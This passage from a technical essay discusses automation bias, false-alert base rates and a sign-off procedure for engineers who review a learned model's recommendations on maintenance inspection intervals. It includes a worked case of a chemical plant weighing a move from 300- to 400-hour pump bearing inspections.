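When the aid was right, students using it still did better than the unaided group, diagnosing nearly every fault correctly compared with about 91%. In earlier studies of a similar task, which Manzey and colleagues review, between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Those who had never seen the aid fail were more likely to accept its diagnoses without checking them properly.

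Evidence from inspection work is more mixed. In *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, Bertović (2016) studied people who evaluate data from tests that look for defects without damaging the part. Participants with an automated aid accepted some of its errors and rejected some of its correct results, which made the measured defect sizes less reliable. She suggests that participants rejected some of the correct results because they misunderstood the task.

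In another of Bertović's experiments, participants checked the work of a supposedly experienced inspector and did better than he had. However, his results contained 13 errors, more than she had intended, and most participants rated their own work above his. A reviewer would have less reason to distrust a model with a good record.

Automation bias may be weaker among professionals. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of it in nine studies and none in four others. The evidence was much weaker where experts did tasks from their own jobs, perhaps because the other participants had little reason to review the advice carefully. An engineer who has to meet a cost target may also have little reason to review it carefully.

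### Why most alerts can be false

False alerts can cause the opposite problem, where people stop acting on correct advice. According to Aviation Week's *False Alerts Test Trust In Predictive Maintenance Systems* (October 2026), maintenance firms are adapting their strategies to balance accuracy and risk.

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alerts when defects are rare. Suppose one engine in 1,000 has a spalling bearing. The monitor detects 99% of these bearings and wrongly flags 1% of sound engines. The table shows the expected results of 10,000 checks.

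| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| 10 engines with a defect | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 9,990 sound engines | 99.9 | 9,890.1 |

The monitor is right 99% of the time, yet only 9.9 of about 110 alerts, or 9%, are real. In general, if a share π of engines has a defect, the monitor detects a share d of those defects, and it flags a share f of sound engines, then

share of alerts that are real = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

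For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1%.

A quick second check, such as an oil sample, can reduce the number of engines that technicians open unnecessarily. If it independently confirms 90% of real defects and 5% of false alerts, about 64% of the confirmed alerts are real. But it dismisses one detected defect in ten, so missed defects rise from 0.1 to about 1.1 per 10,000 checks. That may be acceptable if a scheduled inspection follows soon, but it is much more dangerous if the operator has postponed that inspection because of the monitor.

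Manufacturers also try to reduce false alerts. Airbus (2024) claims that a supplier's knowledge of its own components reduces "No Fault Found" cases, in which a workshop can't confirm the reported fault. Boeing lets airlines decide whether to act on its alerts. It also adjusts the frequency of alerts to reduce clutter and suit customers' preferences. An adjustment that makes an alert less sensitive can increase the number of missed defects.

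A reviewer can learn little about the risk of postponing an inspection from the number of false alerts. In the example, an engine without an alert has about a 1 in 99,000 chance of having a defect. If the monitor actually detects only 70% of defects, that chance rises to about 1 in 3,300, but the number of false alerts stays the same.

### A sign-off procedure

Under the procedure below, the model may bring an inspection forward by itself, but a qualified engineer has to approve any postponement. The right-hand column contains engineering proposals, not legal requirements.

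| Step | Related existing rule | Proposal for a learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier inspection | US airlines may add tasks that don't affect airworthiness without a health-monitoring authorisation | The software schedules it without approval |
| Postponement | Approved aviation and nuclear intervals need a formal decision to change | An engineer who knows the failure mode and the model's limits decides; no answer means refusal |
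| Evidence file | Aviation requires traceable inspection records, and the nuclear method a risk calculation | The file adds the model version, raw sensor data, calibration results and teardown findings |
| Independent reviewer | A second inspector checks certain safety-critical aircraft repairs, but not the choice of interval | A second engineer, with no savings target, examines the file |
| Authority to refuse | A nuclear plant's panel can reject a change | Only a named senior engineer can overturn a refusal, in writing |
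| Expiry date | The US track-inspection waiver lasts five years | Approval ends after one year, or earlier if the model changes |
| Cancellation | Too many track defects restore the legal inspection frequency | Triggers listed in the file restore the fallback interval |
| Record of overrides | The EU AI Act requires that people can override high-risk systems | The operator records each decision, the reason and what the next inspection found |

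The independent reviewer should write down the longest interval that the evidence supports before seeing the model's figure. If the two differ, both engineers have to explain why. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on language models that look for software vulnerabilities, cites earlier research on AI-assisted decisions which found that asking people to decide first reduces over-reliance. Bertović similarly recommends that a second inspector not know the first inspector's findings. She considers it a flaw when a supervisor only watches an inspector or checks the report sheets, because a second check works only if both people actively take part.

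The override record can show whether reviewers accept too many recommendations. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a paper on decision support in industrial tasks, lists an acceptance rate above the system's accuracy as a possible sign of excessive reliance. Suppose a reviewer approves 198 of 200 recommendations, and later inspections show that only 190 were sound. The reviewer approved at least eight unsound ones. A low refusal rate alone doesn't establish excessive reliance, since the recommendations may have been good.

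The operator can also test reviewers directly. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes standard exercises for detecting over-reliance. In maintenance, the operator could give reviewers a file with a deliberate error, such as a load sensor that reads too high, and withdraw it before it affects the schedule. One such file is a weak test, because a reviewer who misses 40% of errors has a 60% chance of catching the first one but only about an 8% chance of catching five in a row.

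### A request to move from 300 to 400 hours

In this invented case, a chemical plant has 120 pumps that each run 6,000 hours a year. Technicians inspect the bearings every 300 hours. About 12 bearings a year develop a defect, which is detectable for 600 hours before failure, and each inspection has a 90% chance of finding it. A model recommends inspecting every 400 hours instead.

At present every defect gets two inspections, so 1% of defects go undetected and cause about 0.12 failures a year. With 400 hours between inspections, half the defects would get only one. The share missed would rise to 5.5% and failures to 0.66 a year, while the plant would do 1,800 inspections a year instead of 2,400.

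According to the request, the model's alerts make up for the missing inspections. In past records, the model flagged 24 of 30 confirmed defects, or 80%. If it also catches 80% of the defects that inspections miss, the plant can expect 0.66 × 0.2 = 0.13 failures a year, about the same as now.

A careful reviewer would question that figure. With only 30 defects, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate extends down to about 61%, and at that rate there would be 0.26 failures a year. Technicians had found all 30 defects, so the records don't show how well the model detects defects that technicians miss. The plant could also keep the 300-hour interval and act on the alerts. If the 80% rate holds, that would reduce failures to about 0.02 a year, so lengthening the interval would lose most of the model's safety benefit.

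| Decision | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|
| Accept for all pumps | Rig tests and teardowns show that defects in the current bearings are detectable for at least 800 hours, so each still gets two inspections |
| Limited trial | The 600-hour figure stands, but the trial pumps have spares and their failure can't injure anyone |
| Refuse | A seized bearing could start a fire and the 600-hour figure stands, or the model's evidence comes from another supplier's bearings |

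The plant could also accept the request on cost alone if a failure can't hurt anyone. Assuming the model's alerts prevent no failures, the longer interval saves 600 inspections a year and adds 0.54 failures, so it saves money if a failure costs less than about 1,100 inspections.

The engineer might run a trial by moving 20 pumps to 400 hours for a year and keeping the other 100 at 300 hours. The 20 pumps would complete 300 intervals. If none failed, the plant could rule out only a failure risk above about 1% per interval, and at 1% the whole fleet would have 18 failures a year. Counting failures is therefore not enough, and technicians should also measure each defect, as in the staged increases described earlier.

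The trial pumps would probably produce only about two defects. The other 100 pumps should produce about ten, and these defects can also test the model's alerts. The technicians should record what they find before they learn whether the model flagged the pump.

### What explanations add

Reviewers need to know why a model recommends a 400-hour inspection interval, but an explanation can also make a wrong recommendation more convincing. *Trusting the Tool* reviews earlier research that found explanations can increase over-reliance on AI, though they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone.

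*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments on AI explanations. In the first, factory workers at Siemens made 9,600 assessments of whether electronic products were defective, based on images. All of them saw an AI quality score, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap marking the suspected defect. In the second, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays with the same two kinds of help.

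| | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Factory workers: wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Factory workers: correct predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Radiologists: wrong predictions overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Radiologists: correct predictions followed | 72.4% | 82.1% |

The heatmap helped the factory workers, but not the radiologists, reject bad advice. This may be because the workers also had a picture of a sound product to compare with the marked spot. The radiologists' overall accuracy still improved, because they followed more of the correct predictions.

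An inspection interval is harder to check than a marked spot on a circuit board. A counterfactual explanation might help by showing what change in the readings would alter the recommendation. The method of Karazian and colleagues produces explanations of this kind, suggesting small, plausible operating changes meant to raise the predicted life by a chosen percentage. For one Scania truck, changing three of eight activity measurements raised the prediction from about 77 to 97 time units.

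The method gave less useful results for most of the trucks. It reached a 5% increase in predicted life in 37.9% of cases and a 30% increase in 16.7%. On average, it had to change more than four fifths of the adjustable measurements, which is a lot for a reviewer to check. The experiments measured only the model's own predictions, so they don't show that a truck driven in the suggested way would last longer. They also did not test whether the explanations helped anyone make a better decision.

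For sign-off, it is more useful to ask the opposite: what is the smallest change that would make the postponement unsafe? In the earlier bearing example, the median life was 12,000 hours divided by the excess temperature in degrees. A measured excess of 10°C gives an interval of about 473 hours at a 1% risk limit, so 400 hours looks safe. But if the true excess were 11.8°C, the limit would be about 400 hours, and a thermometer accurate only to within 2°C can't rule that out. The technician can check the temperature with another instrument, giving the reviewer independent evidence about the reading the decision depends on.

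### Grading review by consequence

Reviewing every recommendation can make decisions worse. In the Siemens experiment, the AI alone had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on defective and sound products) of 95.6%. Workers who saw only its score reached 88.6%, so their changes to its decisions lowered accuracy overall. Workers who also saw the heatmap reached 96.3%, slightly better than the AI alone. Review also takes time, and an engineer with hundreds of routine files to check may give a dangerous one no more attention than the rest.

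An operator can instead match the time spent on review to the harm a wrong interval could do. Suppose a plant's model makes 2,400 recommendations a year. Spending five minutes on each would take engineers 200 hours. They could divide their time as follows.

| Recommendation | Number a year | Review | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep or shorten the interval | 1,900 | None | 0 |
| Postpone, when a failure costs only money | 450 | One hour on a random tenth | 45 |
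| Postpone, when a failure could injure someone | 50 | One hour each from the engineer and the independent reviewer | 100 |

This takes 145 hours and gives each dangerous case two hours instead of five minutes. For the middle group, the engineer signs off a range in advance, such as 300 to 350 hours, and the software may choose only intervals within it. A person has still approved every postponement, but by approving a limit instead of each date. The plant can't use this shortcut where the law requires a separate decision for each change.

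Random checks can find a common problem but may miss a rare one. If nine of the 450 less serious postponements are unsound, a sample of 45 has about a 38% chance of including none of them. The limit therefore has to be short enough that the plant can tolerate the mistakes nobody catches.

Grading also depends on classifying each failure correctly, so the engineer has to approve the classification too and review it when the plant changes. If the plant removes a spare pump or starts pumping a flammable liquid, a failure that once cost only money could injure someone, even though the model and its recommendation stay the same.
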